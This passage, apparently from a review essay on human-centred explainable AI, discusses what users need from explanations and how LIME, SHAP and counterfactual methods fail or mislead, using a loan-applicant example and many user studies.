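| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from Scopus | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
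| *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* | 53 on XAI interfaces | 84.9% |

The 11% figure is also rough. When Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand, they agreed with 88% of them. An error rate of about 12% matters when the share itself is only 11%. But the share was between 9% and 11% at each of the six conference editions they covered, with no sign of a rise. For papers at the main AI conferences, between a tenth and a fifth seems a reasonable estimate. Only 18% of the 617 papers claimed to study interactive explanations.

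The interface survey suggests that HCI researchers too often decide what an explanation should be before they involve users. Although 84.9% of the papers involved people in evaluating the system, only 28.3% involved them in the earlier analysis of what users need, and only 17% did both.

A paper can also count as tested when its test was poor. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to stand in for doctors or pilots, and some had only two or three experts. Many had participants compare the output with an obviously worse explanation, or simply asked whether they found it explainable. A yes to that question is weak evidence, because Garfinkel's students would have said yes about random advice.

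### The case for foundations first

Suh and colleagues want researchers to test explanations on people before releasing them, as drug companies test medicines. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers developed methods before deciding what an explanation is or how to recognise a good one, and should now prioritise those questions over new methods. Only 11% of the 617 papers formally defined explainability.

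LIME's user has to choose how wide a neighbourhood to examine, but nobody has said what aspect of the explanation this choice is supposed to control. Without an agreed target, methods multiply, and practitioners in one survey named 16 techniques for feature attribution alone. Tests of faithfulness also measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. Even a faithful explanation can be inadequate for its purpose. For example, a saliency map may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found, but give no help with the diagnosis or what to do next. In the same survey, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only 11.8% had run a user study. Most of the 34 respondents were academics, so these figures may not hold for industry.

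For evaluation, they propose a compromise between automated scores and user studies. Researchers would choose a particular task, such as debugging or auditing, and test whether an automated score predicts how well people do it with the explanation's help. If it does, the score could replace some later user studies, though not all. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want people at the centre of the field, and regard testing in the intended setting as perhaps the strongest evidence. They object to the stream of new methods but share most of the HCI agenda.

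The most serious objection they consider is that explanation research might follow the path of deep learning, where engineers found methods that worked long before anyone had a theory of them. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because anyone could see whether predictions improved, whereas explanation research has none. This seems right about the past, but it supports user testing at least as much as formal definitions, because how well people perform a task with an explanation is an obvious candidate for the missing measure.

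Moshkovitz and colleagues present counterfactual explanations as an example of a well-defined method, and Wachter and colleagues gave them a precise mathematical objective from the start. Yet the explanation "the bank would have approved you if you were ten years younger" can meet that objective and be perfectly faithful to the model. Later researchers added constraints that rule out changes a person cannot make. They could not have derived the need for those constraints from the original formula, because it comes from the applicant's situation.

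## What users need from an explanation

To explain a refusal to a loan applicant, a designer first has to know what the applicant is likely to ask. One source is the decades of research by philosophers and psychologists on how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from this research, because most XAI researchers seemed to be relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Miller argues that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful.

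### How people explain things to each other

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls this alternative the foil. His running example is an imaginary program that identifies insects and spiders in photographs. In its table of features, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes. If someone asks why the program labelled a picture "bee" rather than "fly", a good answer mentions the bee's stinger and four wings. If they ask why "bee" rather than "spider", the number of legs matters too.

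Our loan applicant, who earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and scored 0.1, could have several foils in mind:

- **Why did the bank refuse me instead of approving me?** The answer is whatever keeps her below the threshold of 0.5.
- **Why me, when my colleague on the same salary got a loan?** Income cannot be the answer, because they earn the same. The answer might be her debt.
- **Why now, when the bank lent to me last year?** Something has changed. She may have borrowed more, or the bank may have retrained its model.

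In its usual form, SHAP compares an applicant with the average applicant, so its figures for income and debt stay the same whichever question she asks. If she is comparing herself with her colleague, the income figure is irrelevant.

A "why" question can be about a cause or a purpose. Miller borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example that planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because somebody designed them that way for a purpose. If our applicant asks why the model counts her debt, an engineer might reply that borrowers with large debts repaid less often in the training data, and a manager might say that the bank wants to avoid losses. Both answers could be true, but she may want only one of them.

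People also tend to explain an event by one or two causes, often ones that are unusual, recent or under somebody's control. As Miller notes, most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang. A complete account of the refusal would include every past application in the training data and the meeting at which the bank chose its threshold. If many applicants earn £30,000 but few owe £20,000, the debt is the natural cause to mention, because it is unusual and the refused applicant can reduce it. But whoever selects the causes can also hide some. A bank could truthfully mention her debt and leave out that her postcode counted against her.

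Miller's review also finds that statistics make poor explanations unless they come with a cause. If the loan officer tells our applicant that most people with her figures default, she will probably ask why they do. This is a problem for machine learning, which finds correlations in past data. In Miller's example, a user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, and it can reply only that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". LIME and SHAP can help show that debt lowered our applicant's score, but they can't show whether debt makes people default.

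Finally, people fit an explanation to what the listener already knows. The applicant knows her own salary but not the bank's threshold, while the loan officer knows the threshold but may not know that the model used last year's debt figure. An explanation written for one of them may therefore leave out something the other needs.

All this evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. Miller expects it to carry over to machines, partly because people attribute human-like traits to them. That seems reasonable, but it needs to be tested with software.

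### Testing "why" and "why not"

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) reports an experiment in which more than 200 people saw examples of how a system behaved. The system was, for example, a wearable device that uses heart rate and other readings to decide whether someone is exercising. One group got no explanations. The other groups were told why the system gave its output, why it did not give a different one, how to obtain a particular output, or what would happen if the inputs changed. The researchers then tested how well everyone understood the system.

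The "why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust. People who got "why not" explanations performed adequately but understood the system less well. Because the device had only two possible outputs, "why exercising?" and "why not resting?" draw the same contrast. The difference therefore probably comes from the form of the answer, since working out a rule from conditions that did not hold takes an extra step. So the result doesn't necessarily contradict Miller's claim that people want contrasts. The participants also hadn't chosen the question, so the experiment did not test contrasts that match the alternative a person has in mind, which are the most useful kind.

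Later evidence gives more support to contrastive explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment with 118 people that compared LIME and another attribution method with counterfactual images, which a neural network generates to show what a picture with a different result would look like. The counterfactual images did better on every measure, including trust and satisfaction with the explanation. Counterfactuals are less useful when the user can't change anything. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of smart homes and offices, included a scenario in which every relevant condition was fixed, and the counterfactual explanation differed from the ordinary causal one only in wording.

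### A bank of questions

Another way to find out what people want to know is to collect their questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (a different Miller) did this for *Questioning the AI* (2020). They first listed the kinds of question that explanation algorithms could answer, worded as a user might ask them. They then showed the list to 20 designers who worked on AI products, asked which questions their users raised, and added the ones that were missing. The table gives the main kinds of question, with versions that a loan customer might ask.

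| Kind of question | At the bank | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which past loans did the model learn from? | Records of the training data |
| Output | What does a score of 0.1 mean, and what happens next? | Documentation |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong about people like me? | Tests on past cases |
| How | How does it treat debt in general? | An interpretable model, or a simple approximation of the real one |
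| Why | Why did I score 0.1? | LIME or SHAP |
| Why not | Why did I not reach 0.5? | A counterfactual |
| What if | What if I paid off half my debt? | Running the model on the new figures |
| How to be that | What must I change to get the loan? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | How much more could I owe and still get the loan? | A search for the range in which the decision stays the same |

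LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals do not address the questions in the top three rows. Answering those depends more on record-keeping and testing than on an explanation algorithm. The designers also raised questions that fit none of the rows, such as what a technical term means, whether the system will change over time, and what happened when other people used it.

The question bank is second-hand evidence, because designers were reporting what their users ask, and it doesn't show how often each question comes up. Starting from the algorithms might also have biased the list towards questions that algorithms can answer, so it is more significant that the list includes so many they can't. Medical experts ask such questions too. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes interviews that Cai and others held in 2019 with pathologists who were using an AI tool for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted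 to know how conservative or liberal the tool's decisions were and what kind of data its developers had trained it on. A pathologist who knows that a tool is quick to report cancer can allow for that on every slide.

### Different roles, different questions

A developer fixing a model asks "why" about many cases to find patterns. An auditor looks for patterns in how the model treats different groups of people, and so needs error rates for each group and permission to run the model on altered cases. A loan applicant needs to know whether the bank had her facts right, what she could change, and where to send a complaint.

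Clinicians have to act on a system's output while a patient waits. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the output within their existing routines, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Both these clinicians and the pathologists were asking what to do with a result, even though their requests sound like opposites. A performance figure helps if it shows when to discount the tool, but many don't. The Dutch clinicians also tried systems out in practice to get a feel for them, and said they had limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors.

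A patient has less technical knowledge than the doctor and a more personal interest in the result. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Bioengineer.org, 2026) reports a clinical scenario study that compared physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. Perhaps doctors need the mechanism to choose a treatment, while patients wonder what would have made the diagnosis different. However, the stand-ins were not facing a real diagnosis, and someone who has just received one may find counterfactuals hard to bear.

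A loan applicant has more reason than a patient to check the explanation she gets for a decision about her. A patient and a doctor usually want the same outcome, but a bank may be happy with a refusal that the applicant wants to overturn.

People in the same role can have different needs too. For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who use screen readers and rely on AI tools to describe objects, documents and their surroundings. Saliency maps and boxes drawn around the relevant part of a picture are useless to them. They also can't look at the object to see whether the AI is right, so they most need an explanation that gives them some way to check the description.

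Participants had worked out their own ways to check the AI. One scanned a tin's barcode first, then checked whether the AI's description matched. Another photographed an object three or four times from different angles and believed the label if it stayed the same. The barcode is the better check because it is independent of the AI. Several photographs can reveal errors caused by a bad angle, but a model that mistakes one kind of bottle for another may do so from every angle. When the AI behaved oddly with money or important documents, one participant called a human volunteer instead.

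When a description was wrong, participants often blamed themselves for poor lighting or for holding the camera badly. Sometimes they may have been right, but they had no way to tell a bad photograph from a bad prediction. Sakib and colleagues therefore want systems to report problems with the input separately from the model's own uncertainty. Sighted people could use this too. Our applicant, for example, might assume she filled in the form wrongly when the bank's data were out of date.

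Participants strongly preferred tools that let them ask follow-up questions. One liked being able to ask whether a shirt was really red and have the tool correct itself to maroon. But someone who cannot see the shirt cannot tell whether the correction was an improvement. The study has six participants so far, so it can identify needs like these but cannot show how common they are.

### What happened when other people used it

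One of the odd questions in the bank, about other people's results, became a research topic of its own. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding Explainability*, call the answer social transparency. They interviewed 29 people who use or build AI systems, and showed them an imaginary sales tool that recommends what price to offer a customer. Beside the recommendation, the tool displayed which coworkers had handled earlier recommendations, what they did, when, and why.

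At our bank, a loan officer might see that three colleagues had overridden the model for self-employed applicants because it handled irregular income badly. SHAP could not have shown this, because the model has no data on what the staff know. The idea extends Bellotti and Edwards's principle that a system should disclose who is acting. But staff may not want their names attached to every decision, and a new employee may copy colleagues who are wrong. The tool in the interviews was imaginary, so the study shows what people thought such information would do for them, but not whether they would decide better.

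Colleagues' opinions seem to matter a great deal to users. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to rate 16 clinical scenarios that varied the AI's stated accuracy, whether the team agreed about it, whether it came with explanations, and several other features. Team consensus had an effect of 0.64 on trust and explainability 0.63, compared with only 0.10 for stated accuracy. Familiarity with the interface had the largest effect, at 0.71.

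The exact ratios should be treated with caution, because the size of each effect depends on how widely the scenarios varied that feature, and nobody was treating a real patient. Still, the low figure for accuracy is worrying. Colleagues' agreement is useful evidence if they have checked the tool, but not if each of them trusts it because the others do. This is a good reason to show why colleagues accepted or rejected earlier recommendations and how those cases turned out, as well as how many colleagues made each choice.

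### When people don't want an explanation

Surveys seem to support the assumption that users want explanations, but they only record what people say they want. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* drew on answers from more than 12,000 patients. According to Refractor's *AI in Health*, 70.2% of them wanted AI whose steps users could see, even if that made it less accurate. The patients did not have to read an explanation or accept a less accurate diagnosis to get one.

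In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that people decide whether an explanation is worth having. They adapt a framework by Sharot and Sunstein, in which people consider, more or less consciously, whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. Each answer can lead them to seek the information, avoid it or feel indifferent to it. Our applicant might read a list of reasons closely if she plans to apply again. She might leave the letter unopened if she expects it to make her feel worse, or skip the reasons if she is sure she already knows them.

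People often misjudge these benefits. A user who thinks a system is nearly always right sees little point in checking its reasons, and someone using an AI financial planner may skip the section on risks because it makes them anxious. Users can also want too much explanation. Beretta and Rinzivillo imagine a user who keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the prediction will help prevent the outcome, when it is entirely outside the user's control.

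AI agents make this harder. If an agent justifies every step of a long task, the user may spend so much time reading that the work never gets done. Explanations before the agent acts can help with planning but may overwhelm the user. Explanations while it acts let the user step in but interrupt them constantly. Explanations afterwards come too late to prevent harm but still help establish who was responsible. Beretta and Rinzivillo leave open which of these is best, and the answer presumably depends on whether the user can undo the action.

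Their article is a position paper with no new data. The framework also has enough parts to account for almost any result, since researchers can always say that an explanation seemed useful to the users who read it and useless or upsetting to those who didn't. To test it, researchers would have to measure what people expect from an explanation before offering them one.

In a qualitative study of clinicians, Rahman (2026) found that explainability was critical for initial trust in a tool but mattered less as they got used to it and learned whether it was useful. One of the blind participants would double-check anything to do with medicine, but did not care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. Users can reasonably ignore an explanation when a mistake would hardly matter. Clinicians with long experience of a tool can also reasonably rely on that experience, as long as the tool has not changed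 and their patients resemble earlier ones. A sensible design might keep explanations short by default and interrupt the user only when the stakes are high, the tool has changed, or the patients differ from earlier ones.

### What people ask for, what satisfies them and what helps them

Researchers often ask people whether they want an explanation, or which of several they prefer, and treat the answer as a measure of what people need. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians gave the best ratings to a box marking part of the image together with a written report. Yet half of them trusted the false diagnoses included in the study. The explanations did not prevent this misplaced trust, though the result doesn't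 prove that they caused it.

Users' satisfaction with an explanation can depend on things that have little to do with the reasons it gives, such as its format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants felt they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. Most of that advantage disappeared when the analysis accounted for format, and what remained seemed to come from a preference for text. A designer who saw only the first result would have changed the algorithm unnecessarily, since rewriting the display was enough.

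Explanations can be written in the user's own terms. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews. The interviewees looked for details of real experience, a coherent story and believable emotions. The team put these cues into instructions for a language model, which explained why a classifier had labelled a review as fake or genuine. In a comparison with 166 participants, people found these explanations more understandable, satisfying and persuasive than highlighted words, and trusted them more.

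Highlighted words are a poor explanation here because fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. The language model instead wrote about cues that people find meaningful, but the classifier may have used others. If the classifier reacted to punctuation, an explanation about missing personal details would be easy to understand but wrong. Naveed and colleagues would judge an explanation both by whether it helps people make sense of a result and by whether it accurately reflects the model. An explanation that only helps people make sense of the result may be good enough for a shopper considering a toaster. Our applicant needs a faithful explanation first, because she could otherwise spend a year paying off a debt that had nothing to do with her refusal. A persuasive explanation is no substitute for a faithful one. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a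 study in which fluent explanations made laypeople more likely to accept an AI's judgment about a skin condition, whether or not it was correct.

Information about an AI's performance can also improve people's decisions without making them feel that they understand the system better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Giving participants the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing them how it had done on earlier cases similar to the current one did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better, so a questionnaire about understanding would not have detected the benefit.

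## Why explanations built for developers fail other users

Users mostly want to know whether an output is right and what to do about it. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps were designed to show how a model behaves. The argument that this mismatch causes trouble has four premises:

1. A post-hoc method reports a fact about the model's function, such as how much a feature moved the score.
2. A user has to judge whether this output is right, or decide what to do next.
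3. Whether the output is right depends partly on things outside the model, such as whether its data are correct. What to do next depends on how the model would treat other inputs.
4. The fact about the function settles neither.

So a user who has only the explanation may be stuck even if the explanation is correct, whereas a developer can investigate further.

Our loan applicant's SHAP value for debt was −0.25. Suppose the bank's debt figure is a year old and she has since paid off most of the debt. The −0.25 still correctly describes how the model scored the recorded £20,000, so she can't detect the mistake from it. She also can't tell from it what would happen if she paid off £10,000. Her score could rise to 0.6 or stay at 0.1, because SHAP computes the −0.25 from averages over many possible applicants, and the score for someone who earns £30,000 and owes exactly £10,000 hardly affects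 those averages.

The argument is weaker for counterfactuals, which are about what to do next. Attributions can also be useful evidence, even if they don't settle the user's question. The students who saw that a classifier relied on snow could tell something was wrong because they already knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law, one participant called SHAP "uninformative", but another thought it would show customers where to inquire further. Our applicant could take the −0.25 as a reason to check the debt figure, if the bank tells her what it used.

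### A typology of failures

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature on failed explanations and sorts them by whether the failure arises in the system or in the user's interpretation. The examples here apply its categories to the bank.

| Failure | Where it arises | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | System | The model is wrong about the applicant, or the explanation misdescribes the model |
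| Competing | System | One counterfactual has her close a credit card and another has her open one |
| Unstable | System | Two nearly identical applicants get different reasons |
| Incompatible | System | LIME and SHAP give different reasons for the same score |
| Mismatched | User | She wants to know what to change and gets a chart of attributions |
| Counterintuitive | User | A loan officer rejects a correct explanation because it contradicts their experience |
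| Biased inference | User | She finds an explanation more plausible because it is longer |

Some of these are only sometimes failures. A counterintuitive explanation may reveal a real fault in the model, as it did when a pneumonia model had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. An unstable explanation may be faithful to a model whose scores change abruptly between similar applicants. The table lists a mismatch on the user's side, but it is usually the designer who chose the wrong kind of explanation.

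Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first. Developers can do this without involving users, and there is little point in testing whether people understand a wrong explanation.

### Different methods, different reasons

Data scientists who apply two explanation methods to the same prediction often get different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed had come across this in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks. The median correlation between the methods' feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order.

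Lending models have this problem too. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) ranked the features of a credit-risk system across a whole dataset. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh with SHAP. A bank that reported the top four reasons would include home ownership if it used LIME's ranking but not if it used SHAP's. *XALIGN* (2026), whose case studies include German credit data, compared LIME with two versions of SHAP and found that they sometimes disagreed about whether a feature value pushed a prediction up or down.

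*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of these methods compute different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. LIME estimates how the score changes near one application, while SHAP compares the application with the average. This is a good defence of the methods, but it doesn't help an applicant whose letter lists "main reasons" without defining the term.

Other differences are harder to defend. LIME generates its variants at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. The same experiment shows how a surrogate can misdescribe a model. The model used age bands and treated everyone in a band alike, but LIME still fitted a straight line across ages. Someone reading that slope could wrongly conclude that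 each additional year of age affects the prediction.

The reasons given for a decision can also change even if the decision stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. Tree-based and linear models got systematically different attributions even when their predictions were identical. A bank could therefore replace its model, refuse the same people, and give our applicant new reasons. Both sets could be faithful to the model in use at the time.

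### Why informative explanations need simple functions

More computing time can reduce random variation in explanations. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved that even when an explanation of one case is computed perfectly, there is a limit to what someone can conclude from it about the model's behaviour on other cases.

Suppose our applicant knows only that the bank's model belongs to some class of functions, F. Her score rules out every function in F that would have given her a different score, and leaves a smaller set, F_predict. Her explanation then rules out the functions that would have given her a different explanation, and leaves F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of other applicants. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that F_predict can produce a pattern of scores on S that F_explain cannot:

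Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

If F_explain can produce every pattern that F_predict can, she learns nothing from the explanation about how the model scores the people in the sample. This test is easy to pass, because an explanation only has to restrict the model's behaviour in some small region where applicants might fall, but the common methods fail it unless the class is simple enough.

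The SHAP results are for decision trees, which sort people using a series of yes-or-no questions and give the same score to everyone in the same final group, or leaf. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions needed to reach any leaf. The table also includes gradients, which are the derivatives used to make saliency maps, and anchors, which are rules such as "applicants who earn under £35,000 and owe over £15,000 are refused".

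| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness | Functions whose slope has a limit and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
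| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The idea of the proof for SHAP is to build a tree that gives our applicant the same explanation but gives any finite group of other applicants any scores we choose. Her SHAP values depend only on the overall average score and the scores of possible applicants who share her income, her debt or both. A tree of unlimited depth can put each member of the group in a leaf so small that it contains nobody with exactly her income or debt. The scores in these leaves then affect her SHAP values only through the overall average, which the tree can correct elsewhere. The tree can therefore give the group the chosen scores and still give her −0.15 and −0.25, so her SHAP values don't rule out any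 scores for the group.

The trick fails if the tree's depth is limited. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and once a sample requires all of them, none is left for adjusting her SHAP values.

Collecting more explanations does not help either. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, although the result for anchors requires that the rules do not overlap.

If a counterfactual gives £45,000 as the nearest income that would get our applicant a loan, she knows that every smaller change would fail. But most software searches for a nearby change without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. She would then know only that £45,000 would work; even £46,000 might not.

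She could conclude more if the bank also told her how fast the score can change. Suppose it reported that an income of £50,000 would score 0.6, and guaranteed that the score never moves by more than 0.05 for each £1,000 change in income. Any income between £48,000 and £52,000 would then score at least 0.5, if her other figures stayed the same. In the abstract for an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026), von Luxburg, one of the paper's authors, proposes a remedy of this kind, in which explanations come with concrete, valid interpretations.

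The theorem covers only tables of data, and it assumes the data are distributed so that two random applicants almost never share an exact figure. Real applicants often do, particularly on yes-or-no features such as being self-employed. The theorem also counts a function as possible until the explanation rules it out with certainty, however unlikely training is to produce it, though a user might reasonably settle for less than certainty.

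The positive results are weak too. Any tree a bank can store has a maximum depth, so SHAP becomes technically informative once the bank reveals that depth. But for a tree of depth 30, the argument in the proof requires a sample of about a billion applicants. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient. They add that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging.

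### Taking attribution for causation

A correct and stable explanation can also fail because someone misreads it. When the *EUCA* (2021) study tested explanations on end users, all of them found feature attribution intuitive. One participant, considering a health scenario, said that it showed the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors". But attributions don't measure what happens when someone changes a feature. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports similar preliminary results. Shapley explanations made people think they knew how to change an outcome, but only counterfactuals and transparent explanations significantly improved their ability to do it.

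Our applicant might likewise try to pay off her debt. Even if a lower debt figure would raise her score, paying off the debt might not, because she might have to empty her savings, which the model may also count. Counterfactuals may also mislead people about causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, consider whether people mistake facts about a model for facts about the world.

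Making explanations easier to read may not prevent users from misunderstanding them. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found an explanation easiest to understand when they did well on questions about what it stated but badly on questions about what it left unspecified. They were filling the gaps with their own assumptions.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth and first demonstrated it with objects such as bicycles and crossbows. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion.

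The participants played private lenders on a loan website. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees (here 100), estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with red cells for features that raised the risk and blue cells for features that lowered it. They could also load more requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction. One group of 107 crowd workers took part online, and another 40 people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part on a video call with a moderator.

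At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. Only the online group also gave a rating before seeing any explanations.

| Stage | Online (107 people) | Moderated (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting the model's output for eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
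| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Online participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and moderated participants 2.85, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Between the SHAP stage and the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group lowered their ratings. The online group's final ratings were lower than those it gave before seeing any explanations.

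Participants had learned something, since they did better than guessing and their wrong answers were closer to the correct ones than chance would predict. But they had trouble combining individual explanations into a general understanding. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that gender also affected those predictions.

The experiment does not show that SHAP caused most of the overconfidence. The online group already rated its understanding at 4.33 without SHAP, and everyone who took the test had seen SHAP values. The test questions were also about the model in general, whereas a loan officer may only need to understand the current case. But an officer who thinks they know how the model works is likely to apply that belief to the next case, with no test at work to reveal whether they are wrong.

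Writing down an explanation significantly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group, whose members spent longer on it. Online participants stayed confident until they saw their scores. A bank might therefore learn very little if it only asked its staff to reflect on how well they understood the model.

### Data scientists misread explanations too

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of explanation with ten novices and ten machine-learning experts. The experts were more critical of how complete the explanations were, though the overall difference in ratings was not statistically significant. Because the study measured satisfaction and trust, it doesn't show whether the experts understood the explanations better, since a critical user can still misread a chart.

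Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use explanations to find faults. They trained models on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and introduced six common problems. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. They gave the data, a model and an explanation tool to eleven data scientists at a large technology company. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

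On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers asked about each one and counted any expression of doubt as noticing. Four of the eleven noticed the false ages. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One who saw the spike at 38 wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and freely available.

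In a follow-up survey, 197 people with machine-learning experience saw charts from the same models. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it as no less ready for use and were no more likely to mention suspicions about it. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. Everyone had access to a tutorial, but for explanations of single predictions, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on the axis meant, and more than half did not understand it at all.

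Experience helped somewhat. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model. Kaur and colleagues did not test anyone without the tools, so their results can't show whether the tools did more good than harm. The results do show that developers often don't check explanations, even though they are able to. A loan officer knows more about lending than these participants did, but probably knows less about SHAP values.

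### What better methods, training and definitions can fix

Many researchers respond by improving the methods. Some replace LIME's random variants with a fixed procedure, so that the same case always gets the same explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Bove and colleagues find this surprising, since people normally use explanations to learn about a model rather than to decide what model to build. *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) instead displays several methods side by side, so that experts can see where they conflict. This could help a developer decide which to trust, but an applicant would have little basis for choosing. Better methods can fix instability and unfaithfulness, but they do not stop people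 from mistaking an attribution for a cause. Nor does more accurate computation get around the theorem, which already assumes perfect computation.

Training aims to improve how users read explanations. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 69% of online participants and 85% of moderated participants agreed that the procedure helped them assess their own understanding. A bank could train its loan officers in a similar way. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) explores correcting misreadings through conversation. Training loan applicants is much less realistic because they may see only one explanation in their lives. Training also can't help users find information that an explanation doesn't contain, or make an unfaithful explanation faithful.

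Moshkovitz and colleagues propose formally defining what an explanation is for before building it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests a modest version for comparing two methods, in which researchers first check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare their assumptions about missing features. This would separate real errors from harmless differences. A designer with a formal definition would also see that SHAP is the wrong tool for advising an applicant what to change. But a definition alone would not prevent misreadings. Users may never see it, and most of Kaur and colleagues' participants could not describe the axis on a chart that came with a tutorial.

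### The case for interpretable models

Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Is Not Post-Hoc Explanations*. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) add that post-hoc explanations often leave even developers unsure what to do next. If a model rates someone as high risk because of a good credit score, the explanation shows that the model's reasoning is wrong but not how to correct it. Garouani and colleagues prefer to control what a model learns during training.

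This is the strongest of the replies because an interpretable model needs no surrogate that could misdescribe it, no random sampling and no choice between LIME and SHAP. The theorem also supports it to some extent, because if most explanations are reliable only when the model is simple, a bank that wants reliable explanations has to limit its model's complexity anyway, and may then be able to show people the model itself. But a function can be simple in the theorem's sense and still be unreadable, since even a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves.

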